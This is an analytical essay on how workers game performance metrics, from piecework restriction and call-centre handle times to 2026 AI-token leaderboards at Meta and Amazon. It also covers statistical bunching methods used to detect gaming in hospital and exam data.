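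Companies could also get around a promise not to cut piecework prices. Roy quotes John Mills, a former telephone engineer, who recalled that Western Electric had a reputation for never cutting a price. Mills wrote that the reputation was accurate, but if a job paid more than the company thought suitable for that class of worker, the company had its engineers redesign the job and then gave it a new price. Workers in Roy's shop believed that the Methods Department did the same by changing a drill size or the set-up of a machine.

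Mills's account bears on an old argument about why workers at Hawthorne restricted output. Elton Mayo, who led the Harvard researchers, thought the wiremen did so because they did not understand management's economic reasoning. Roethlisberger and Dickson also doubted the men's stated reasons, since none of them had personally experienced the cuts they feared. But a man who had never seen a formal rate cut might still have seen a job pay less after it was redesigned. And if restricting output prevents cuts, workers who do it will rarely experience one.

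Everyone on a job was paid the same price per piece, and one fast worker could get it cut for all of them, so colleagues had a reason to police each other. Joe Mucha, who ran Roy's machine on the day shift, checked his totals and warned him not to exceed $10.25 a day. Roy points out that constant talk of rate cuts does not prove that fear of them made workers cap their output. Testing that would mean removing the fear and seeing whether output rose.

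Workers had even more reason to hide their speed while the company was setting a price. When Roy worked on gears that had no price yet, two colleagues told him to go slowly, and he turned in 64. By the next day the company had set a price, and he made 150 in seven and a half hours. Working slowly during a time study is gaming in the full sense, because it affects the price without affecting how long the job really takes. It is also close to Goodhart's original observation about money. The company relied on the time a part normally took, and that regularity failed because the company was using it to set pay.

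Operators who capped their output on a priced job could turn in an accurate count of parts and still conceal how much they were able to make. They also kept a reserve of finished parts, as the wiremen had kept back connections, which helped the concealment by making the daily record look steadier than the work was.

### The same factory thirty years later

In his 1979 book *Manufacturing Consent*, Michael Burawoy asked why workers work as hard as they do, instead of the usual question of why they don't work harder. He had spent ten months in the 1970s as a machine operator in a Chicago factory. While reading Roy's thesis, he began to suspect that they had worked for the same company, and Roy's union branch number confirmed it. A large corporation had bought the factory since Roy worked there.

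Operators there still capped the output they reported, now at 140% of the standard rate, and still kept reserves of finished parts. But Burawoy saw their efforts to "make out", or beat the rate, as an absorbing game. Workers who play for the satisfaction of winning and the respect of other players work hard and tend to accept the rules of the game. The piece rate may therefore have raised effort up to the cap while discouraging it beyond that point.

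Roy measured his losses against his own fastest pace, so they do not show that the shop would have produced more without piece rates. His experience of repairing defective parts suggests that it would not have. That work carried no bonus and nobody expected one, but his colleagues still told him to take his time.

Roy once saw Tony idle at the next machine and assumed he had reached his quota, but Tony was stalling on a time study. The two kinds of idleness looked the same, and Roy could tell them apart only because Tony was willing to explain. Researchers can get such explanations through participant observation, which means doing the job alongside the people they study.

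Roy's estimates of lost time are harder to extend to other workplaces. He thought he was roughly average among the drill operators, with four more skilled and seven less. But they all worked in a single shop in wartime, when workers could not easily change jobs and unions had agreed not to strike. Slowing down may have been one of the few forms of protest left. Burawoy found that the practice outlasted the war, but he happened to work in the same factory, so his findings are little evidence about others.

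### Counting interviews and cases

Office workers had more reason to push their numbers up. *The dynamics of bureaucracy* (Blau, 1963, second edition; first published 1955) describes two government agencies, one of which found jobs for the unemployed. That agency at first judged its interviewers mainly by how many interviews they held, so they held quick interviews that placed few people in work. Managers then added other measures, including how many applicants each interviewer referred to employers and how many got the job.

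Placements are much closer to the goal than interviews are, but counting them caused a different problem. Only the interviewer who filled a vacancy got credit, so some interviewers hid vacancy notices from their colleagues. Blau compared two sections of the office. In the more competitive section, the people who competed hardest made the most placements, yet the section was less productive overall than the more cooperative one. Individual placement counts thus rewarded behaviour that probably lowered the total. The comparison is imperfect because the two sections also differed in job security and in how much their supervisors relied on the records.

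The employment office became a standard example. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises V. F. Ridgway's 1956 review of the same title, which begins with the employment office and goes on to similar cases. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of each month they picked quick ones and left urgent but difficult cases waiting. Factory managers who wanted to set monthly production records put off repairs. Both the investigators and the managers did real work, but they chose it for its effect on the count. The neglected repairs are an early instance of the multitask problem.

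Ridgway also considered whether several measures would work better than one. Using several leaves staff to judge whether a gain on one measure is worth a loss on another. A composite score settles this by giving each measure a weight, but somebody has to choose the weights. Ridgway reported that a composite used by the US Air Force had led to low morale and antagonism between crews. According to *Holding accountability to account*, the 1938 book *Measuring Municipal Activities* had already concluded that numerical measures mostly did not suit city services, partly because most services have several purposes and weighing them against each other is a matter of judgement.

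Ridgway also argued, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, that people tend to treat even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. If so, a flat wage will protect the unmeasured part of the work less fully than it does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because counting may itself shift effort. Ridgway collected cases in which measurement had gone wrong, so his review does not show how often it goes right.

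### Shortening the average call

Call centres had their own version of the interview count, average handle time, long before software began scoring agents' conversations. LeadAdvisors' *Average Handle Time (AHT)* defines it for phone calls as talk time plus hold time plus follow-up time, divided by the number of calls. SQM Group, a call-centre research firm, puts a typical call at 424 seconds, with 341 seconds of talk and 83 of wrap-up. Shorter calls let the same staff answer more customers, so many managers set a target for handle time.

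A call-centre agent can lower her average call time by hanging up on some callers almost immediately. Suppose she has taken 50 calls at an average of 424 seconds, and the target is 400. If she hangs up on four more callers after five seconds each, her average falls to 393, although she has not worked any faster and those four people have queued for nothing. ITWeb's *Why is my problem not being sorted the first time?* (2010), an article supplied by a company in the industry, describes agents doing this once their average exceeds the target, but gives no figures.

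Agents can also transfer a difficult caller to a colleague, or give a quick answer that leaves the problem unsolved. Both tactics exploit the way average handle time is calculated per call rather than per problem solved. A problem that takes ten minutes to solve properly is recorded as one 600-second call. If the agent gives a partial answer in four minutes and the customer has to ring back for another eight, the centre records two calls averaging 360 seconds. Its average handle time is 40% lower, even though it spent 20% more time on the problem.

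Repeat calls are expensive. McKinsey's *Why are your customers calling you again* reports that they made up about 20% of calls at an American energy company's call centre, which cost $200 million a year to run. But customers call back for many reasons, and the figure does not separate calls caused by a handle-time target from those that would have happened anyway. The closest academic work is about transfers at a bank's contact centre. Its researchers, writing for the trade organisation ICMI, suggest that managers ask whether their scorecards put too much weight on handle time, but this does not establish the size of any effect.

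Short calls can be a sign of good service when agents are free to take as long as they need, because an agent who knows the answer reaches it sooner. In a case study by the polling and consulting firm Gallup, the call-centre teams with the best scores for customer service and for solving problems on the first call had calls 6.1% shorter than the other teams'. A manager who concluded from this that everyone should keep calls short would be making the mistake behind causal Goodhart, because a tighter target doesn't teach the slower agents the answers.

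## Interviews and field reports from algorithmically managed work

A call-centre agent who hangs up on callers to lower her average call time knows how the centre calculates it. An employer might therefore keep the calculation secret to prevent such tricks. One online platform for freelancers did so, and the management scholar Hatim Rahman spent more than three years studying how the freelancers reacted.

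### A score with a secret formula

*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) draws on interviews, archival data and Rahman's own observations as a registered user of a freelancing platform. The platform introduced a secret algorithm to get scores that meaningfully distinguished freelancers from one another. Ordinary star ratings do this badly and are easy to influence. A freelancer who knows her score is an average of stars can plead for a five, or refund a client who seems about to give a two. Such moves are harder to plan when the formula is unknown.

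The freelancers felt controlled by the score but could not work out what it rewarded. Some experimented with ways to raise it, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their response depended partly on whether they were high or low performers, but also on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen. Presumably a designer can stay away after an unexplained drop if she has plenty of clients elsewhere, but not if she needs the platform to pay her rent.

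Workers can protect a score by working less. Some of the freelancers Rahman studied turned down unfamiliar clients for fear that one bad job would spoil a good score. The platform hid its scoring formula, but they still acted with the score in mind, and the platform lost some of their work. The machinists Donald Roy studied also held back work to protect themselves, although they knew exactly what the company paid per part.

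Secrecy also discourages honest improvement. The claims clerk with *k* = 1 and a bonus of 0.5 does 0.5 units of real work and 0.5 of gaming. If the insurer hides its formula and the clerk now thinks that any effort, honest or not, has a one-in-five chance of counting, the expected bonus falls to 0.1. Real work and gaming then both fall to 0.1, so gaming still makes up half of what the clerk does. Secrecy raises the share of real work only if it hides the dishonest ways to earn the bonus better than the honest ones, or if good work is rewarded in some other way, for instance when satisfied clients come back.

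Rahman calls the freelancers' situation an invisible cage, meaning that they could not predict the criteria for success or how those criteria would change. Unannounced changes are a stronger defence against gaming than secrecy alone, because they can make a trick that worked last month useless, but they can also make useless what a conscientious freelancer has learned. Rahman's interviews are good evidence of these harms, but interviews cannot establish how much gaming the platform prevented, or therefore whether secrecy was worth it.

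### Amazon's warehouses

Some Amazon warehouse workers also start out without knowing how their employer scores them. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes a worker who found out in the first week, when managers quoted a rate and the worker wondered how they knew it. Others searched online or asked colleagues. The score is tasks completed per hour, which a colleague can explain in a sentence, so a platform that wants to hide how it scores workers needs a more complicated formula.

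In a two-year study, Cheon followed three online communities run by warehouse workers. She spent two or three hours a week on them at first, and at least 20 hours a week during two later two-month periods. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 American warehouses, for 81 minutes on average. In the online discussions, workers put the standard for a newly hired picker at more than 200 items an hour and the peak-season standard at 420. They often swapped tips for raising their rates.

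Scanners automatically record only receiving, stowing, picking and packing, not restocking a packing station, clearing away empty containers or training a new colleague. One interviewee who trained others had to enter a code by hand, because otherwise she would have appeared idle in the computer. Entering the code improves her record and makes it more accurate, so it is not gaming. Amazon gives some of the unscanned work to people in separate roles, which is one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies for the multitask problem.

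Workers told Cheon about "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system. Cheon and Erickson judge that the tricks mostly suited management because they helped keep rates high, and doubt that Amazon would bother to block them. They compare the tricks to the game of "making out" in the factory Michael Burawoy studied, which also served the company.

This reassuring finding calls for caution for two reasons. A trick that keeps the rate high helps a manager who is responsible for the rate, but it may not help Amazon's customers. Cheon and Erickson also expect that workers withheld some tricks that Amazon could identify and stop, and these may well be the ones that harm Amazon most.

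Many of the workers Cheon approached refused to talk. Most cited their non-disclosure agreements or said they had no energy left, and many doubted that she was independent of Amazon. People who post in online forums may also be more discontented than their colleagues, or more interested in how the system works. None of the interviewees was a manager, and Cheon did not observe work inside the warehouses. Access through Amazon might have solved that problem, but Cheon and Erickson thought it would have constrained what they could report. The study is therefore good evidence of how workers understand their rate, but weak evidence of how their tricks affect deliveries. It is even weaker evidence about injuries, for which safety records are a better source.

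### Acceptance rates and ratings

Couriers and drivers have more freedom than warehouse workers to choose when they work, which gives them other ways to influence their metrics. Kusk and Bossen, cited by Cheon and Erickson, found that food couriers adjusted their tasks, hours and vehicles to get more out of the job and relied on other couriers for advice.

Suppose a courier receives 100 offers in a week, and 40 pay too little to be worth taking. If she refuses all 40, her acceptance rate is 60%. But if 25 of the bad offers come at a predictable time of day, she can go offline then. She still makes 60 deliveries, but out of 75 offers, so her rate is 80%. The platform loses little, because she would have refused those 25 jobs anyway, but it can no longer use her rate to judge how willing she is to accept whatever it offers.

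She could also raise the rate by accepting bad offers and cancelling them a few minutes later, unless the platform also counts cancellations. Cancelling hurts the customer, whose food goes cold while the platform looks for another courier. If she delivers the bad offers instead, she is worse off and the platform gets what it wanted. The same rise in the acceptance rate can therefore hurt the platform, the customer or the courier. Interviews can help to explain which of these a courier chose, and researchers can use changes in acceptance-rate rules to measure the effects.

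Workers often bear the cost of getting high ratings. Tech Policy Press cites the driver Sarah Mason, who reported in 2018 that she was losing money trying to flatter customers into rating her highly. Customers who enjoy the extra attention lose nothing, and a platform that wants happy customers may be content. But ratings become less useful for choosing drivers if they increasingly reflect who can afford to please customers. One driver's account cannot show how often this happens.

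### Tokenmaxxing at Meta and Amazon

In 2026, employees at several large technology companies inflated their recorded use of AI tools, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. Their employers had begun tracking this use, often in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Amazon employees inflated the figure even though the company had told them it would not count.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after the AI model Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The employees used over 60 trillion tokens in total in 30 days. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times the mean for all employees.

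A figure like that is possible because token counts have no ceiling, but it does not prove gaming. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But engineers at Meta told Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that many colleagues ran an AI agent that consumed huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One developer blamed some outages on carelessly generated code.

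Another Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted the usage itself, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If that was the goal, some of the apparent waste may have served it. The engineer was guessing, but it is hard to identify gaming without knowing what the employer wants.

The Information, a technology news site, revealed the leaderboard in early April, and it went offline two days later. According to a notice on the page, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta also had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers. It had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and had introduced larger bonuses for its highest performers. Neither step tied pay to token use, but an employee could easily have suspected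 a link.

Fear of a low number seems to have motivated engineers as much as the wish for a high one. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, who had no interest in the leaderboard, told Gergely that he was inflating his count so he wouldn't look like he used too little AI. He asked an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes that he threw away. At Salesforce, where engineers could look up each other's spending, many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone aimed for 5% above last month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year even if the work stayed the same. The men in Western Electric's bank wiring room also set their pace by their colleagues' numbers, but there group pressure held output down.

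Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. According to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*, it then began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. A group of employees built one of these leaderboards, KiroRank, which ranked staff by their use of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. High users could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory.

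On May 12 the Financial Times reported that some employees were running Amazon's in-house AI agents on trivial tasks to raise their token counts. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that Amazon had told staff token use would not factor into performance reviews. Several employees told the newspaper they worried managers were watching it anyway.

They had some reason to worry. A year earlier, Lazarus (2025), in *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion*, had reported that Amazon's smart-home business required employees seeking promotion to prove that they had used AI. Asia Business Daily reported that another Amazon unit asked employees in performance reviews how they had used AI to innovate or work more efficiently. People Matters, a human-resources publication, relayed a Guardian report that managers had dashboards showing how often their staff used certain AI tools.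 These policies concerned AI use in general, so Amazon's assurance about token counts may still have been accurate, but an ordinary employee had no way to check it.

Employees could have had reason to inflate their counts even if they thought Amazon was probably telling them the truth. Suppose an engineer believes there is a one in twenty chance that her manager will hold a low count against her, and that this would cost her a $10,000 bonus. Her expected loss is $500. Writing a script that sends pointless prompts takes her an hour, and her employer pays for the tokens, so the script is worth writing even though she is 95% confident in Amazon's assurance.

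Some Amazon employees admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated to climb the AI leaderboard. One did so after managers said the employee was not using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) adds that the managers said this in a performance review, and that the employee described maximising the count as "the most fun I've had at work". Many comments under the announcement of the leaderboard's closure reportedly asked for its return. This enjoyment resembles the pleasure in workplace games that Burawoy described. The employee was motivated by criticism from management, a public ranking and enjoyment, and we cannot tell from the interview how much each mattered. The Microsoft engineer is a clearer example of perceived stakes being enough to lead a worker to game a metric, because he described only the fear of standing out.

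Amazon closed KiroRank in May. Its internal announcement said the project had achieved its aim of making people aware of AI tools, but employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. In a statement quoted in Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026), Amazon said KiroRank was never a formal or approved tool and "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". Amazon also said it measured token use to understand costs and efficiency. If Amazon's account is right, employees inflated a metric that other employees had invented and the company had never adopted.

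Other companies were growing uneasy about the bills. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) quotes a consultant at Bain & Company who said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers would pay $4 million a month.

### Amazon's warning to its engineers

On October 27, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). It explains that the company would rather judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, so some teams had used token counts, adoption of AI tools or the number of code changes instead. Terkowitz calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets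 could raise costs and make software needlessly complex.

He also defends them, saying that Amazon had found they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that he expected this to continue for some time. The memo as published gives no figures for this correlation. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo explains it partly by saying that people who are neither adopting AI nor increasing their "output metrics" are falling behind. If those output metrics include code changes, which AI tools make easy to produce, part of the correlation is between two numbers that both rise with AI use.

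According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Terkowitz advises managers to find out why people at the 10th percentile use AI so little, and to check whether the output of those at the 90th has risen to match their usage. An engineer whose work does not benefit from AI should explain why, and the company will treat this as "a finding, not a failing". This advice is sensible if the metric fails mainly among the highest scorers, as it would if a few people had found very easy ways to inflate it.

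Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, had been doing something similar. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he spoke to the biggest spenders to see what they were building. The company also renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped. Gergely thinks the scheme worked, partly because a tokenmaxxer would have faced an embarrassing conversation, though most of the evidence comes from the executive who ran it. Talking to heavy users does have an advantage over using a secret formula, because honest ones can explain what the tokens were for.

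Some stakes remained at Amazon. Terkowitz told engineers that it was appropriate to use these metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether they count in formal reviews or promotions, so it would do little to reassure engineers who were already worried in May. Amazon had also adopted a replacement measure, called normalised deployments, that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to the goal than a token count, though somebody has to decide which code is useful.

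### How common was tokenmaxxing?

The number of articles about Amazon makes the evidence look broader than it is. Most of their reporting on cheating comes from interviews by two outlets, the Financial Times and 404 Media. Reporters look for people with a story to tell, so they are less likely to interview an engineer who ignored the leaderboard. Those who did cheat might exaggerate their ingenuity in an anonymous interview, or leave out the parts that could get them fired. 404 Media withheld the exact methods to protect the people involved, which was reasonable but makes their accounts harder to check.

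Amazon's claim that the metrics still correlate with output and its employees' stories of a corrupted ranking could both be true. Suppose 20,000 people appeared on a leaderboard and one in 500 cheated. Those 40 cheaters would be more than enough to supply stories for several articles. If their AI use counts stayed within the normal range, they would barely affect the overall correlation between AI use and useful output. But if all of them reached the top, they could take 40 of the first 50 places.

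The companies could collect better evidence without much difficulty. According to Gergely, employees at Meta could view the prompts behind a colleague's token count. With such access, a company could draw a few hundred sessions at random and have engineers judge how many served any purpose. To find out whether the leaderboard caused the waste, it would also need sessions from before the leaderboard began, or a comparison like the one in a study that measured work under an AI-use quota.

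## Statistical traces of gaming in performance data

Bunching lets researchers look for a response to a threshold without interviewing anyone, and sometimes without data from before the threshold existed. It is hard to estimate how many results near the threshold would be normal, because nobody observes the results workers would have had without it. Economists faced this problem when they studied taxpayers who report incomes close to the point where a higher tax rate begins. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) reviews the method they developed, which has since spread to fields such as education and regulation.

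### How the bunching method works

Suppose a delivery platform pays a bonus to couriers who complete 100 deliveries in a week. A researcher has 2,420 weekly totals between 70 and 124 deliveries. She sorts them into bins of five and plots the distribution. She then sets aside a window around the threshold, here 85 to 109, where the bonus could plausibly have changed the totals. She fits a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extends it across the window. A straight line is enough for this example, though real studies usually need a more flexible curve. Finally, she subtracts the counts the curve predicts from the actual counts.

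| Deliveries in the week | Observed weeks | Predicted weeks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–74 | 324 | 320 | +4 |
| 75–79 | 294 | 300 | −6 |
| 80–84 | 282 | 280 | +2 |
| 85–89 (window) | 230 | 260 | −30 |
| 90–94 (window) | 170 | 240 | −70 |
| 95–99 (window) | 70 | 220 | −150 |
| 100–104 (window) | 420 | 200 | +220 |
| 105–109 (window) | 210 | 180 | +30 |
| 110–114 | 162 | 160 | +2 |
| 115–119 | 134 | 140 | −6 |
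| 120–124 | 124 | 120 | +4 |

There are 250 more weeks than the line predicts just past the threshold, which economists call the excess mass, and 250 fewer just short of it, called the missing mass. The obvious reading is that couriers lifted 250 weeks over the threshold, about 40% of all the weeks recorded at 100 to 109 deliveries. Using the middle of each bin, the researcher can also estimate that the delivery counts for these weeks rose by about eight on average.

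The gap here lies below the threshold, so couriers were pushing their totals up. When workers stop on reaching a target, the gap lies above it, as in Donald Roy's record of his own hours in the machine shop.

The predicted counts are the weak point, because the data inside the window can't show what the counts would have been without the bonus. If many couriers work five days a week and make about 20 deliveries a day, totals will cluster near 100 with or without a bonus, and a straight line won't predict that cluster. The predictions will also be wrong if the bonus affects couriers outside the window. For example, some who are far behind by Friday may give up, and the researcher would then be fitting her line to totals that the bonus had already changed.

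Even with perfect predictions, the table would look the same whether the couriers completed the extra deliveries, shifted them from the following week or invented them.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Some English hospitals gamed the four-hour target for emergency patients. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching method to study the target's effects on patients. They estimate that it cut affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%.

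In a longer working version of the paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) explain that the target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of $300 for each late patient, while the average payment it received for treating a patient was $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In some departments, a patient's name changed colour on the computer screen as the deadline approached.

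The data cover 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, the researchers report that more than 10% of patients left in the ten minutes before the deadline. They had no data from before the target and no English hospitals without it to compare, so they had to infer what waits would otherwise have been.

They sorted the visits into ten-minute bins and started the window at three hours, where the distribution visibly changes. They then moved the end of the window until the excess before four hours equalled the gap after it, which put the end at 400 minutes. The excess and the gap match by construction, so this is not evidence that the method worked. Patients who would have stayed past four hours but left in time saved 59 minutes on average. The average saving across all patients, including the many who were never near the deadline, was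 seven minutes.

Staff could have produced the same spike by writing down false times. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded waits, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9 if nobody is inventing times, and concluded that less than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. They also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. Hospitals willing to falsify freely would presumably have falsified a little more and avoided the penalty.

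Hospitals also gamed the target by admitting patients to wards, which stops the clock. Among patients who left in the hour before the deadline, the target raised the admission rate by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. The additional admissions led to no detectable increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, so the researchers regard them largely as placeholders. Because the government pays hospitals for each admission, its payments for inpatient care still rose by about 5%.

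Yet 30-day mortality in this group fell by 14%, or about four deaths per thousand patients. After a year the reduction was about 3%. Faster care, rather than the extra admissions, seems to be the reason. Patients with the most dangerous diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting times and the largest falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but mortality fell by about the same amount.

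The mortality estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were like those who still waited more than four hours. If staff had hurried the healthier patients, their better health could explain why fewer of them died. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse records of earlier illness, which if anything would make the estimate understate the reduction in deaths. The comparison also holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it estimates what would happen if the government dropped the target, not how hospitals changed when it was introduced in 2004.

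A spike this large is strong evidence that people responded to a target, but not that the response caused harm. Many of the patients in the spike got faster care, and some survived because of it. The placeholder admissions probably weakened the link between a hospital's recorded waits and the quality of its care, since they improved the record without improving the treatment. Pressure on a proxy can weaken its link to the goal and still advance the goal overall.

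### Sales that move towards a deadline

A deadline can cause bunching in time, as when the pharmaceutical salespeople pulled sales forward to reach a quarterly quota. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) looked for a yearly version of this pattern in manufacturers' sales, because pay for salespeople and executives often depends on annual revenue but isn't proportional to it. Sales also vary with Christmas and other seasons, but companies end their accounting years in different months, so the two patterns can be separated. After adjusting for the season, Oyer found that sales were higher at the end of the accounting year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning.

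The low first quarter is more informative than the high final one, because extra effort before the deadline could explain a good final quarter but would not obviously make the next one worse. Steenburgh, who describes Oyer's data as covering many industries, considers the pattern consistent with people inside the firm responding to their incentives. They may have pulled sales forward from the new year, or merely relaxed once it began. Company-wide revenue doesn't show which happened, or whether any shifting of sales harmed the company.

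Prices can show what gaming costs an employer. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading seller of business software whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% above that. A saleswoman has already sold $1 million this quarter, and a customer is ready to sign a $500,000 contract at the start of the next. If she waits, she will be back on the 5% rate and earn $25,000. If she offers a 20% discount to sign now, she earns 15% of $400,000, or $60,000. She gains $35,000, while her employer loses $100,000 in revenue and pays the extra commission.

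Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and he estimates that this mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. Routine discounting at the end of every quarter would not explain the difference, because it would lower prices whether or not the salesperson stood to gain. The sales were real, so an audit that checked only whether each contract existed would have found nothing wrong.

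### Exam scores just over the pass mark

Scores on the Regents Examinations, New York's high-school exit exams, used to spike at 65, the minimum pass. Teachers at each student's own school marked the papers. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school, reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie et al.) estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

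Someone who knew the scores must have adjusted them to produce a jump like that. Harder study is not a plausible explanation, because a student in an exam hall can't aim for 65 and avoid 64 the way a courier with a running total on her phone can stop at exactly 100. Later events support this. According to the Fordham Institute's *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation in New York*, the tampering appeared to end after New York moved to centralised marking. Students near the pass mark still had as much reason to study, but their own teachers no longer decided whether they passed.

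Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) also used the reforms to estimate how the extra points affected students. They find that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. They argue that the inflation helped weaker students who might otherwise have dropped out, but hurt stronger ones, who moved on without a firm grasp of the introductory material.

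The Fordham Institute's account mentions a possible "cultural norm" of sparing students the consequences of failing, such as having to retake the exam. If that is right, many teachers with no stake of their own falsified scores because their students had a lot to lose. A supervisor who likes a struggling picker might enter an excuse for her idle time for the same reason. An employer who considers only how a metric affects the person recording it could miss this motive.

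### Suspicious answers in Chicago classrooms

Teachers can also raise scores without creating a spike, for instance by correcting a few answers on every sheet. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for this in Chicago's public schools, using elementary pupils' answers to every question on annual multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt used two kinds of clue to detect cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped and then fell back the next year, when the pupils had different teachers. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as an unlikely block of identical answers across many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either can happen innocently, and in most classes the two were nearly unrelated. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a jump and a fall rose steeply. They extrapolated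 the weak relation among ordinary classes to this group and counted the excess over that prediction as cheating. This is the logic of the bunching method, with ordinary classes in place of the bins outside the window.

By this count, teachers or administrators cheated on at least one test in about 4% to 5% of classrooms a year. The true share was probably higher. When the researchers changed three consecutive answers on real answer sheets for a quarter of a class, their method detected only 4% of cases. With six answers changed for half the class, it still detected fewer than 60%. The method produced few false positives, flagging only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had raised scores by six questions for half the pupils.

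Cheating also rose with the stakes, as Campbell's claim predicts. Test scores had served mainly as information until 1996, when schools where too few pupils reached the national standard in reading began to be put on probation and pupils in some grades had to pass the tests to move up. In classes one standard deviation below average, the rate of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points in response to probation and by about 0.65 in response to the promotion rule, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, where few pupils were in danger of failing, showed no significant change.

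Suspicious statistics don't prove cheating, so the school system agreed to a direct test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the system retested 117 classrooms a few weeks after the spring 2002 exam. Specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version of the exam and guarded the answer sheets. The table gives the average reading results. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

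| Type of class | Gain on the original test since 2001 | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half their gains within weeks. Pupils may have tried less hard on a retest that did not count, but the randomly chosen classes lost very little. Regression to the mean does not explain the losses either, because classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains. The retest distinguished these two high-scoring groups, both of which a manager with only the original scores would have praised. The difference was less sharp in maths, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and the classes with honest-looking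 gains lost 3.3.

### Spikes without gaming and gaming without spikes

Employers tend to set targets at round numbers, and workers who fill in their own timesheets tend to round their hours, so a spike at a 40-hour target may only reflect rounding. Researchers can check for similar spikes at round numbers with no target attached, such as 30 and 50 hours. Data from scanners and delivery apps mostly avoid this problem because the devices count automatically.

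People may also leave the data. Suppose a warehouse fires pickers who repeatedly score below 100 items an hour. After a few months there will be few scores below 100, even if no picker has changed how she works. Dismissals create a gap below the threshold without a matching excess above it, so comparing the gap with the excess can reveal dismissals. But a researcher who adjusts the window until the two are equal, as in the hospital study, gives up that check. Schools can deliberately change whose scores count. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier studies in which schools under pressure over test scores placed more pupils in special education. In Chicago, the official figures left out the scores of many special education pupils.

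A lot of gaming leaves no spike in the data. A device that moves the mouse all day raises a worker's activity score, but not to any particular number. Workers who don't know the exact threshold, or who want a margin of safety, will overshoot it by different amounts, which spreads the excess too thinly to see. The hospital data could also hide gaming, because the clock started when a patient entered the emergency department, so any time spent in an ambulance outside would be missing. A smooth distribution is therefore only weak evidence that a metric hasn't been gamed.

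When a spike appears, the most likely innocent explanation is real extra effort near the threshold. To separate effort from falsification, a researcher needs a second record of the same work, one that the worker cannot alter. The Chicago retest was such a record. For the couriers, customers' confirmations that their food arrived might serve the same purpose.

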